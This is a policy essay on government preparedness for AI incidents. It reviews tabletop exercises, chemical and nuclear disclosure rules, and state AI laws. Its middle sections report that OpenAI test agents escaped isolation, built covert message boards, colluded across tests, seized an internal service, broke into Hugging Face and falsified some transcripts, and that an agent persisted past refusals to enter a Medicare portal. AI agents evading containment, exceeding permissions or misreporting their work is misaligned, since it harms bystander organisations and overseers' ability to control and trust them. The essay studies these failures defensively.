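The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute ran on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then a hint that China might have developed AGI. People from government, industry, universities and think tanks attended the symposium. Participants in the simulation played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors, including China.

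The institute wrote the scenario and introduced it with its own research on AI risks. It mainly concluded that existing crisis responses may be too slow for AI incidents and may cope badly with ambiguity. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies and doubted that anybody could write a comprehensive one.

Huang is probably right that a comprehensive plan is impossible, but this simulation opened with a much narrower problem, which was whether a particular lab had lost control of a particular system. The participants had only the intelligence report to go on. A duty officer with that lab's list of emergency commands would at least know whom to call and what to ask.

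That same spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. People from government, universities and business discussed the scenarios, partly in breakout groups. The event was four times as long as a RAND game, which gave people time to argue about causes as well as responses. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that day.

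In July 2026, members of the US Congress took part in a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, in which they had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). AI was only the attacker's tool, so a developer's hazard analysis would have helped little unless the attacker was using that developer's model.

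### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The exercises most relevant to Mylius's proposal were three sessions of 15 to 20 senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. RAND published the findings on 1 July 2026.

The officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the first, criminals were using a fictional frontier AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the players' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The organisers designed the scenario themselves, drawing on published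 research in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

#### Deciding whether it was a crisis

Participants spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding to it. AI-enabled cyberattacks aren't immediately recognizable as such, and a steady rise in ordinary crime can become a national emergency without any single event marking the change. The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an escalation.

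Loss scenarios would help only a little with this, because the right trigger depends mostly on harm outside the company, such as how many hospitals or banks are under attack at once. Officials can choose a number without knowing how FlowGPT's safeguards work. But the developer might notice the problem first, as a rise in suspicious accounts. A hazard analysis that covered misuse could identify which of the developer's internal figures would give the earliest warning, and the government could then ask the developer to report them once they passed an agreed level.

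Officials also had trouble deciding what to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. A government can run such simulations before any crisis, mostly without a developer's help.

#### Depending on the developer

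The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so during the crisis they depended on what its developer chose to tell them, including voluntary risk assessments that might be biased. They asked for their own technical experts and for structured information sharing between developers and government. They also saw that public funding and procurement could give a government leverage to obtain more information.

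This is the strongest support for Mylius's proposal in these exercises. Senior officials from three countries faced an AI crisis and found they lacked roughly the kind of information that a company's hazard analysis contains. It is also a warning, because a loss scenario is another account from the developer. A government that received a hundred loss scenarios but had nobody to check them would know more than the FlowGPT players did, but would depend on the developer just as much.

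One advantage of loss scenarios over a general risk assessment is that outsiders can test them. Suppose FlowGPT's developer had written, before releasing the model, that its monitoring could miss an attacker who split the work across many accounts. Officials could have asked a body like the UK AI Security Institute to try that. During the crisis, they could have asked how many linked accounts the developer had found, and whether anybody had looked. If the developer had said only that it considered the risk of misuse low, officials would have had much less to follow up. The two remedies therefore work better together, since experts need to know where to look and someone has to test the scenarios.

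The government in the exercise had leverage over FlowGPT's developer from the start because it was funding the company. But acting against the developer meant admitting that it had supervised the company badly, and accepting the economic and political consequences of harming a national asset. Mylius treats the problem as officials' lack of information, but in this scenario they also had reasons not to want that information. A government in that position might file away an alarming loss scenario without building a plan from it. An independent regulator might be a better recipient for these scenarios than the ministry that funds the company.

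#### The second model

Players lost the leverage they had in the first turn because of the open-weight competitor. A government can press a developer to suspend accounts or tighten its monitoring, but once people have copied a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it. Participants also found that safeguards were harder to apply.

Most of a loss scenario's value to a response plan is gone once the model's weights have been released. A plan entry like the one built from LS7.3.1 is no use against copies on thousands of private computers. A hazard analysis could still have helped earlier, by treating the release as a control action and examining why a company might release the weights when it shouldn't. That is a reason to share such scenarios before a release.

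The officials' remaining options were to protect the likely targets and warn people. They thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also debated whether to keep intelligence about the threat within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

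Loss scenarios would raise the same question for companies and governments. A developer might show its hazard analysis to one government and then learn that officials had passed it to ten others because of a crisis. It would be sensible for any sharing agreement to specify in advance which parts may go to allies. Governments could probably share the list of emergency commands more widely than the explanation of how each command might fail.

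#### How much the design determined the result

Some of these findings follow from how the organisers designed the exercise. They gave players a developer whose claims nobody could check, then reported this as a problem. They also chose to include the loss of leverage in the second turn. An institute that tests AI models has an interest in concluding that governments need independent testing, although the conclusion is reasonable.

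The players' long debate over whether this was a crisis is better evidence of how senior officials behave, because the scenario let them declare an emergency in the first ten minutes and they didn't. The same issues dominated in all three countries, which makes it less likely that one talkative participant caused the result. But all three groups had the same storyline and hosts, which could also explain the similarity.

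### Private exercises at AI companies

AI companies hold their own exercises but publish very little about them. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios they thought a major event would happen within six to 12 months.

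OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss and work through a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios also mentions that such an event might begin with a swarm of agents breaking out of an internal testing environment, or with somebody finding an unexpected use for an available model. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* presents both as scenarios that companies have discussed.

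The planning that Axios describes is mainly political. Executives expect a public revolt after a disaster and want to influence the laws that would follow, so much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. These exercises begin after what hazard analysis calls the loss, and officials would learn little about containing a rogue agent from a company's plan for dealing with angry legislators.

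The report makes Mylius's first premise more likely, namely that companies have, or could produce, scenarios that governments lack. At least one frontier company already has staff who write scenarios and take colleagues through them. A government could ask for the technical scenarios as they are, which would be much quicker than waiting for a full STPA. They would lack a systematic account of causes, but the government could ask the company to add one for the two or three that looked most serious. Axios doesn't mention any officials taking part in the companies' exercises, and inviting a few would be a modest start.

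### What this evidence can establish

A single small exercise can show that a gap exists, provided the participants would have the same job in a real incident. If 11 experienced officials can't work out how to shut down a group of compromised machines, that is worth knowing. Exercises are much weaker evidence of how common a gap is or what would close it.

RAND's researchers first invited officials whose offices dealt significantly with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people whom earlier invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest. This is a sensible way to find players with something to contribute, but it probably selects people who know more about AI, and worry about it more, than the officials who would be on duty during a real incident.

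A more serious weakness is that RAND's researchers set out to learn which capabilities players wished they had and which playbooks somebody needed to write. Notetakers recorded what players asked for and whatever else the discussion implied would be useful. With that method, it is unsurprising that players turned out to want a response plan. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks from Robot Insurgency, but players never had to say which they would give up to get the others.

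The hosts of each exercise wrote up its findings, and no exercise had a comparison group. Smith and colleagues slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs, which improves the discussion but makes the runs harder to compare. A common finding across the exercises is that governments depend on companies for information. CISA considered this important enough to hold two exercises on it, and it also came up in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the FlowGPT sessions. But three of these came from RAND and used variants of the same method, so they are not independent confirmations.

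Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may start with some of what earlier players asked for, such as a way to attribute the attack quickly, or may receive a finished playbook to criticise. If those groups do no better, the earlier players' requests will look less convincing. A version in which players receive a developer's loss scenarios would be easy to add.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

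Even a well-designed exercise is useful mainly if it helps people handle the next real incident better. Practitioners tend to assume that it does. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that checklists and response plans are not enough and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose their blind spots. That is plausible, but an exercise can expose a blind spot without anyone removing it afterward.

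Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that many organisations hold an exercise because they heard it was a good idea and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable outcome. Hurley's interviewees recommend setting measurable objectives, as HSEEP does. But nearly all the findings from the AI exercises above describe what participants discussed or wanted, so later exercises have no baseline to compare their results with.

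Measuring how exercises affect the response to real incidents is harder. In public health, years may pass between an exercise and the next serious outbreak, and by then many participants will have changed jobs. Cybersecurity has far more incidents, but organisations that hold exercises are probably better run in other ways too, so simply comparing them with organisations that don't would make exercises look more effective than they are. Researchers face both problems with severe AI incidents.

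CISA spent part of 2024 rehearsing how information about AI incidents should reach it, and still missed the nine emails about its leaked cloud keys in 2026. This one case isn't a fair test of the exercises, because the leak had nothing to do with AI and the agency had lost many people in between. But exercises train individuals, and what participants learned was of no use to CISA after they left unless someone had written it into a procedure that their successors followed.

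Researchers could test Mylius's third premise, that real scenarios prepare officials better than invented ones, without waiting for a disaster. RAND's two-hour format would suit this test. RAND could hold 20 sessions, randomly assigning ten groups to practise first on a company's loss scenarios and ten to practise on invented ones. Every group would then face the same new incident. The researchers would choose the measure beforehand, such as whether a group, before accepting the company's reassurance, asks if the system is off.

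If eight of the ten groups with company scenarios asked the question and only two of the other ten did, the result would be fairly convincing, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. With seven groups against three, the figure is about 18%, which is too high to conclude much. So 20 sessions would detect only a large benefit. At 12 players each, the sessions would need 240 people, about twice as many as took part in Viral Uplift. That is a lot, but realistic for an organisation that has run hundreds of these games. The study would still measure only how people perform in an exercise, so a few of the groups should also get an unannounced phone call some months later.

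## Whether shared scenarios would have helped in the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and in July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nothing on the public record suggests that any government had a loss scenario for either incident, so whether one would have helped is a matter of judgement. But the record of who knew what, and when, is detailed enough to rule out some answers.

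### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
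|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring alarm led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and the tests resumed |
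| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public a day later |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The company informed law enforcement. The White House's technology adviser received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

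The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to leave out the events of May and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

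Nearly everything in the table therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. The most important entries embarrass the company, which makes them easier to believe, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident was smaller, but the notification was worse. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", both of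 which seem fair.

It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, makes it possible to divide up the delay:

- **Up to 54 days** before OpenAI found the breach, which it had documented by 12 August after reviewing billions of agent runs
- **About 29 days** before OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare
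- **Nine days** before Services Australia's news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles in person on 1 September, and the breach didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage.

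ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI attributing its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have come forward much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

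### Whether a hazard analysis could have contained these failures

Much of the Hugging Face scenario had been published ten months before the attack, in Mylius's research-agent example. The second hazard in that example is an agent creating unauthorised communication channels, and one of the commands that could contribute to it is a shutdown that comes too late (UCA7.3). On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, but the test continued.

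There were other warnings. METR had assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not ones that could withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, mention an earlier Anthropic model that escaped its test environment after a simulated user told it to, and cite media reports that OpenAI had heard warnings about its training approach.

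Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, KQED reported. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the industry foresaw the incident, because Hugging Face didn't yet know where the attack came from, and a forecast that criminals will use AI agents doesn't cover a developer's own test attacking a bystander.

Mylius's example also doesn't include hundreds of agents from separate tests pooling their work. The closest it comes is a second copy of the agent that might collude with the first. A competent analysis in early 2026 would probably have included the scenario "agents in a cyber test reach the internet and attack an outside company". It would probably not have predicted the scale of the cooperation, though by June OpenAI had seen enough inside its own systems to add that.

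The Medicare scenario is much simpler, and Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". An agent requests data from a website, is refused, and keeps trying. Any analyst who listed "request data from a website" as a command and asked when it would be unsafe should have found this. Mylius's choice of losses makes the failure harder to find, because all six are losses to the company, and harm to an outside website would appear only indirectly, as a legal or reputational problem for the developer. An analysis that counted losses to outsiders would very likely have included the failure, but no analyst would have named this particular portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

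### What a government could have done with the scenario

A US agency that had the Hugging Face scenario could have done the most good before June. It could have asked OpenAI what its staff would do if they saw a test agent reach the internet without permission, who would decide, and whether the test would stop while they investigated. If OpenAI had then adopted a rule to stop the test first, and had followed it in late May or on 27 June, the July attack probably wouldn't have happened when it did. That would have required an official to ask the question, the company to change its procedure, and tired on-call staff to follow the new rule. The US practices of October 2026 recommend automatic shutdown when a test agent reaches the internet without permission.

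For several weeks after the incident began, the scenario would have been useless to the agency because nobody told the agency anything. The next opportunity to use it came with Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, when an official who had the scenario might have called every developer running cyberattack tests and asked whether any test agent had been online that week. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so such a call could have saved up to four days. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's research systems and gained administrator access to a cluster on 19 July. Preventing that would have been valuable, mainly to OpenAI.

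The episode also exposes weaknesses in the illustrative plan entry built from LS7.3.1. That entry lets a company restart its agent after finding and closing the route the agent used. OpenAI could arguably have met this condition on 7 July, since it had blocked the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet the next day. A better condition would also require the company to explain why the agents were trying to leave. The entry's 15-minute shutdown also assumes a single agent with a single switch. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, but didn't find and shut down the last active version from the same family of models until 29 July.

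A shared scenario could have helped in the Australian incident only if it had reached the Australian government. A US company would most naturally share scenarios with US officials, who had no particular reason to think about an Australian statistics portal.

If Services Australia had received the scenario anyway, officials might have moved the data off an ageing system, as the responsible minister requested after the breach. That would have been sensible even without an AI scenario, because human attackers can also find an insecure portal. Officials might also have given AI companies a phone number. An exercise in which a message arrived in the middle of the night would have shown that the public inbox was a poor way to reach anyone, but an invented scenario would have worked as well for this as a company's real one.

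None of this would have stopped the agent from taking the data, which it did in about an hour in June. But the delay mattered because the portal stayed vulnerable to anyone else who tried the same thing, and the government couldn't check what had happened while the evidence was fresh.

### Foresight, notice or authority

Those who blame a lack of foresight can point out that OpenAI had the facts in time but didn't grasp what they meant. People can interpret an alarm more easily if they have already read a description of the failure it might signal. OpenAI's own remedies support this view, because a hazard analysis could have recommended all of them in the spring. The company is writing severity levels for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and is clarifying who may pause a test. It also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes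 that a severe alert is false. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California similarly alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves less weight because the company has improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Google's STPA pilot had the same hindsight problem.

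The counterargument is that officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. Even with a perfect scenario on file, the Australian government would have acted no differently in the months between the breach and OpenAI's email. In the United States, no federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident, Covino and colleagues write. A California emergency services official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of the state's reporting law, according to Mission Local.

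CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) mostly takes this side. Published six days after OpenAI's disclosure, it called for mandatory incident reporting, including for models used only inside a company. It warned that incidents within a lab's own systems can stay hidden and that the public might be seeing only a small part of the problem. The Medicare breach had already happened by then, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. CNAS also wanted reporting rules to show the government companies' monitoring and security practices, which is closer to what a hazard analysis contains. It doubted that the main federal centre for testing AI could use such information on a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart.

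In the Australian case, late notice explains part of the delay better than a lack of shared scenarios does. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have saved about four weeks, and a direct line to the right official would have saved most of another nine days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the breach. A loss scenario might have helped during that period by showing the company's own staff what to look for in their logs, such as agents that carry on after a website has refused them.

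In the Hugging Face incident, the main problem was inside OpenAI, where one team's observations didn't reach the people making decisions. This was partly a failure of foresight and partly a failure of colleagues to notify each other. A government that had the scenario would have had a modest chance of fixing this in advance and almost no chance of fixing it in July. Prompt notice to the government on 27 June might have helped more, if the official who received it understood why a message board between test agents was alarming. Without a scenario or an available expert, a duty officer could easily have agreed with the on-call staff.

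Government authority made little difference in either case. OpenAI stopped its tests without an order once it understood what they had done, and an official with the power to stop them sooner wouldn't have known to do so. In Australia the agent had finished months before anyone could have given an order. The remaining question was enforcement. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

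### Correcting the scenarios with CAST

An incident that nobody fully foresaw can still improve the next set of scenarios. Investigators using CAST (Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory), STPA's counterpart for real accidents, start with a loss that has occurred and ask which controls should have prevented it and why they didn't. Mylius notes that investigators have used it on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. If a company already has an STPA, investigators can use its diagram and list of unsafe control actions to check whether the incident followed any of the paths the analysts expected.

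The following corrections are an illustration, based on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

| Part of the analysis | Mylius's example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Six, all the company's | Add damage to outside organisations |
| Control diagram | One agent, its monitors and the Blue Team | Add agents in separate tests that can influence one another, on-call responders, and the leaders above them |
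| Unsafe control action | The shutdown comes late | Add that staff restart the tests before they know why the agents were trying to leave |
| Causal factors | Pressure to finish research; security staff without authority | Add that what one team has seen doesn't reach the people handling a later incident |

An investigator should keep the original causal factors in LS7.3.1 but mark them as unconfirmed. OpenAI's report neither mentions nor rules out commercial pressure or a lack of authority on 27 June, and only interviews with the people on call could establish whether either was a factor.

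No independent investigator has yet published such interviews. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that METR's report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures, which were outside its scope. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. But METR stresses questions about what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. An investigator using CAST would look just as closely at why the staff acted as they did.

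Even the records need checking, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It said it worried, while editing the report, that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator that depends on a company's invitation will have the same worry.

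The Australian government's side of the Medicare incident would be easier to analyse, because almost 100 pages of its correspondence are public. They show that the email reporting the breach went to an inbox that staff checked daily, and that a weekend and several days of technical validation passed before anyone messaged the people who could call OpenAI's chief executive. An investigator could draw these steps as a control diagram and propose that Services Australia tell the national coordinator as soon as an AI company reports a breach, before its own staff have confirmed it. The investigator would need OpenAI's records to explain the 29 days before the email.

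## What AI companies and hazardous industries already tell governments

For decades, chemical and nuclear operators have had to tell outside emergency planners how their plants could harm people nearby. AI companies have far lighter duties. California already collects summaries of some of their risk assessments, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and the European Union gets longer reports from companies that have signed its code of practice. Under the older rules, planners have the legal power to request information, and what they ask for differs slightly from what Mylius proposed.

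### Chemical and nuclear plants

| | US chemical plants | Most hazardous EU and UK sites | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator hands over | Worst-case and alternative release scenarios | A safety report and information for an external emergency plan | An emergency plan, and exercise scenarios in advance |
| Who receives it | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and local planners | The site's regulator and the authority that writes the external plan | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state and local governments |
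| Exercises | A notification exercise every year; a tabletop exercise at least every three years if the plant's own staff respond to releases | A test of the external plan at least every three years | An exercise with outside authorities every two years |
| Who else may read it | The public, in reading rooms and under strict limits | The public, on request, without the sensitive parts | The public can read exercise reports but not security details |

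The US rules for chemical plants followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress created local emergency planning committees of officials, firefighters, health workers and industry representatives. A plant that holds listed chemicals above a set quantity must name a coordinator to work with its committee and promptly supply any information the committee needs for its plan. This duty is more useful to planners than a fixed form, because they often discover what they need only when they start writing.

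Plants send their release scenarios to the EPA under its Risk Management Program, which covers nearly 12,000 sites. In the worst case for a toxic gas, engineers assume that the largest vessel or pipe empties in ten minutes in calm, stable weather, which keeps the cloud concentrated. They can't assume that anybody closes a valve. They calculate how far away the gas would still be dangerous and estimate how many people live within that distance. The alternative scenario has to be a more likely accident, such as a split hose, and engineers may assume that alarms and shut-off valves work. Plants update their submissions at least every five years.

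A planner can use these figures to decide which streets to evacuate and which schools to warn first. The submission includes little about causes. Most of these plants must also carry out a hazard analysis, but they keep the full analysis on site and send the EPA only outline details, such as the method, the date and the main hazards. Under the US chemical rules, planners therefore learn mostly how fast the harm spreads and whom it reaches, which LS7.3.1 lacks, and receive little of what LS7.3.1 contains. An AI ministry might likewise get more from a page on what could leave the company, how quickly, and who would suffer than from a long account of why the security team hesitated.

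The EPA had planned to put the scenarios online. Security officials objected that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access. Under the resulting rules, anyone can go to a federal reading room, show identification and read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, as well as those for plants near their home or work. Visitors can take notes but not make photocopies. Officials can use the scenarios for emergency planning but face fines for disclosing them without permission.

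This compromise lets planners see the material but makes it slow for anyone else to collect in bulk. AI loss scenarios would probably need tighter limits. A worst-case release scenario describes how bad an accident would be, but a loss scenario also explains how the safeguards fail, so an attacker could learn something useful from just one.

Release scenarios also cover only the hazards on the regulator's list. In April 2013 a fertiliser business in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had filed a plan with the EPA about a leak of ammonia gas, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the programme didn't cover.

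European law comes closer to Mylius's idea. Under the Seveso III Directive, operators of the most hazardous sites write a safety report that describes possible major accidents, what might trigger them, and either how likely each one is or the conditions in which it would occur. Operators also give the authorities information for an external emergency plan, which the authorities must write within two years unless they decide, with reasons, that the site doesn't need one. In the United Kingdom, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, the local authority writes the external plan and can charge the operator for writing and testing it.

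#### Nuclear planning zones and exercises

Emergency planning around US nuclear plants starts from accident analysis but doesn't depend on any one accident. In 1978, a task force from the NRC and the EPA considered a range of accidents, up to a core meltdown, and how the radiation dose would fall with distance. It recommended that authorities plan for direct exposure within about 10 miles of a plant and for contaminated food and water within about 50. Plans for large reactors have generally used those distances since.

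This suggests a use for loss scenarios that Mylius doesn't mention. Officials could study a hundred of them once to set general requirements, such as how quickly an agency must be able to reach a company at night. The requirements would still be useful in an incident that no scenario described.

Nuclear operators also agree with state and local authorities in advance on which instrument readings or events would trigger each of four levels of emergency. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted such triggers too. Once a nuclear operator declares an emergency, it has 15 minutes to notify the state and local authorities. By comparison, OpenAI told Australia of the Medicare breach about 29 days after documenting it.

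The operator normally writes the scenario for its own exercise, which raises the same concern about steering as an AI company's scenario would. The NRC's rules reduce this risk. The operator must send the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days ahead. Scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle and include an attack on the plant and an event with little or no release, so that players don't learn to expect the same crisis. FEMA judges how the outside authorities perform, and the NRC judges the plant. If an operator doesn't correct a serious weakness in emergency preparedness within four months, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down.

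Outside planners can stop a plant from opening. In the 1980s Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham reactor because it believed people could not evacuate that part of Long Island in time. The finished plant never entered commercial operation, largely because of that dispute.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Planners know which fire service would respond to an accident at a chemical plant and which hospital would receive the injured because the plant has a fixed location, but an AI incident may not have one. If OpenAI had filed a scenario with planners near its San Francisco offices, they could not have helped a statistics portal in Australia. A national or international recipient would make more sense, but it would be further from the people who have to act.

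The physics of a chlorine release is also much better known and doesn't change from year to year, so a five-year update is reasonable. Frontier AI companies release new models several times a year, and a new model might easily get past a safeguard that stopped the previous one. The organisational part of a loss scenario should last longer, because security staff who can't overrule research leaders will have the same problem with the next model.

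Regulators can decide which chemical plants to cover because they know roughly how many tonnes of each substance are dangerous. The US state AI laws instead use the computing power spent on training a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Planners also can't map the area that a leaked copy of training code would affect, as they can for a chemical release.

This last difference is less serious than it looks, because the nuclear figures were rough too. The 1978 task force relied partly on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and an NRC-appointed review group concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. Planners could still use the planning distances because they needed only approximate ones. An AI planner might similarly manage with an engineer's estimate of whether an agent could send out the code in minutes, hours or days.

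The administrative parts of these regimes would be the easiest to copy because they don't depend on a fixed site or a well-understood hazard. These parts include a named coordinator, a power to ask for information, a deadline for notification and an outside evaluator.

### AI disclosure rules

Three US states have passed similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue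 and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The table compares these laws with the EU's code, two federal arrangements from 2026 and the industry's own agreement.

| Arrangement | What companies provide | Recipient | Must it include a loss scenario? | Would emergency planners see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No, but a summary could contain one | Probably, if they need to know |
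| New York, RAISE Act | The same | An office in the state's financial regulator | No, but the office can add requirements | Only if the office passes it on |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The state's emergency management agency | No | Probably, if they need to know |
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each model, partly based on risk scenarios | The European AI Office | Partly | Not routinely |
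| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access to models | Federal agencies | No sign of it | Unclear, because the process is classified |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside audits | Mainly the auditors | No sign of it | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other member companies | No | Not so far |

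#### California

Under SB 53, a large developer sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

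LS7.3.1 might qualify. An agent that sends out code against its developer's wishes is arguably evading control, and the law counts intangible property, so the loss of valuable enough code could exceed the $1 billion threshold. A fall in the company's share price wouldn't count.

Even then, the company would have to provide only a summary of its assessment. It could write that it had considered the risk of an internal agent getting round oversight and judged its safeguards adequate. To help anyone write a plan, it would have to include details from the same assessment, such as that the most likely failure was a late shutdown because security staff couldn't overrule research leaders. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer, so a company that knew about this weakness would take a risk by calling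 its safeguards adequate. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

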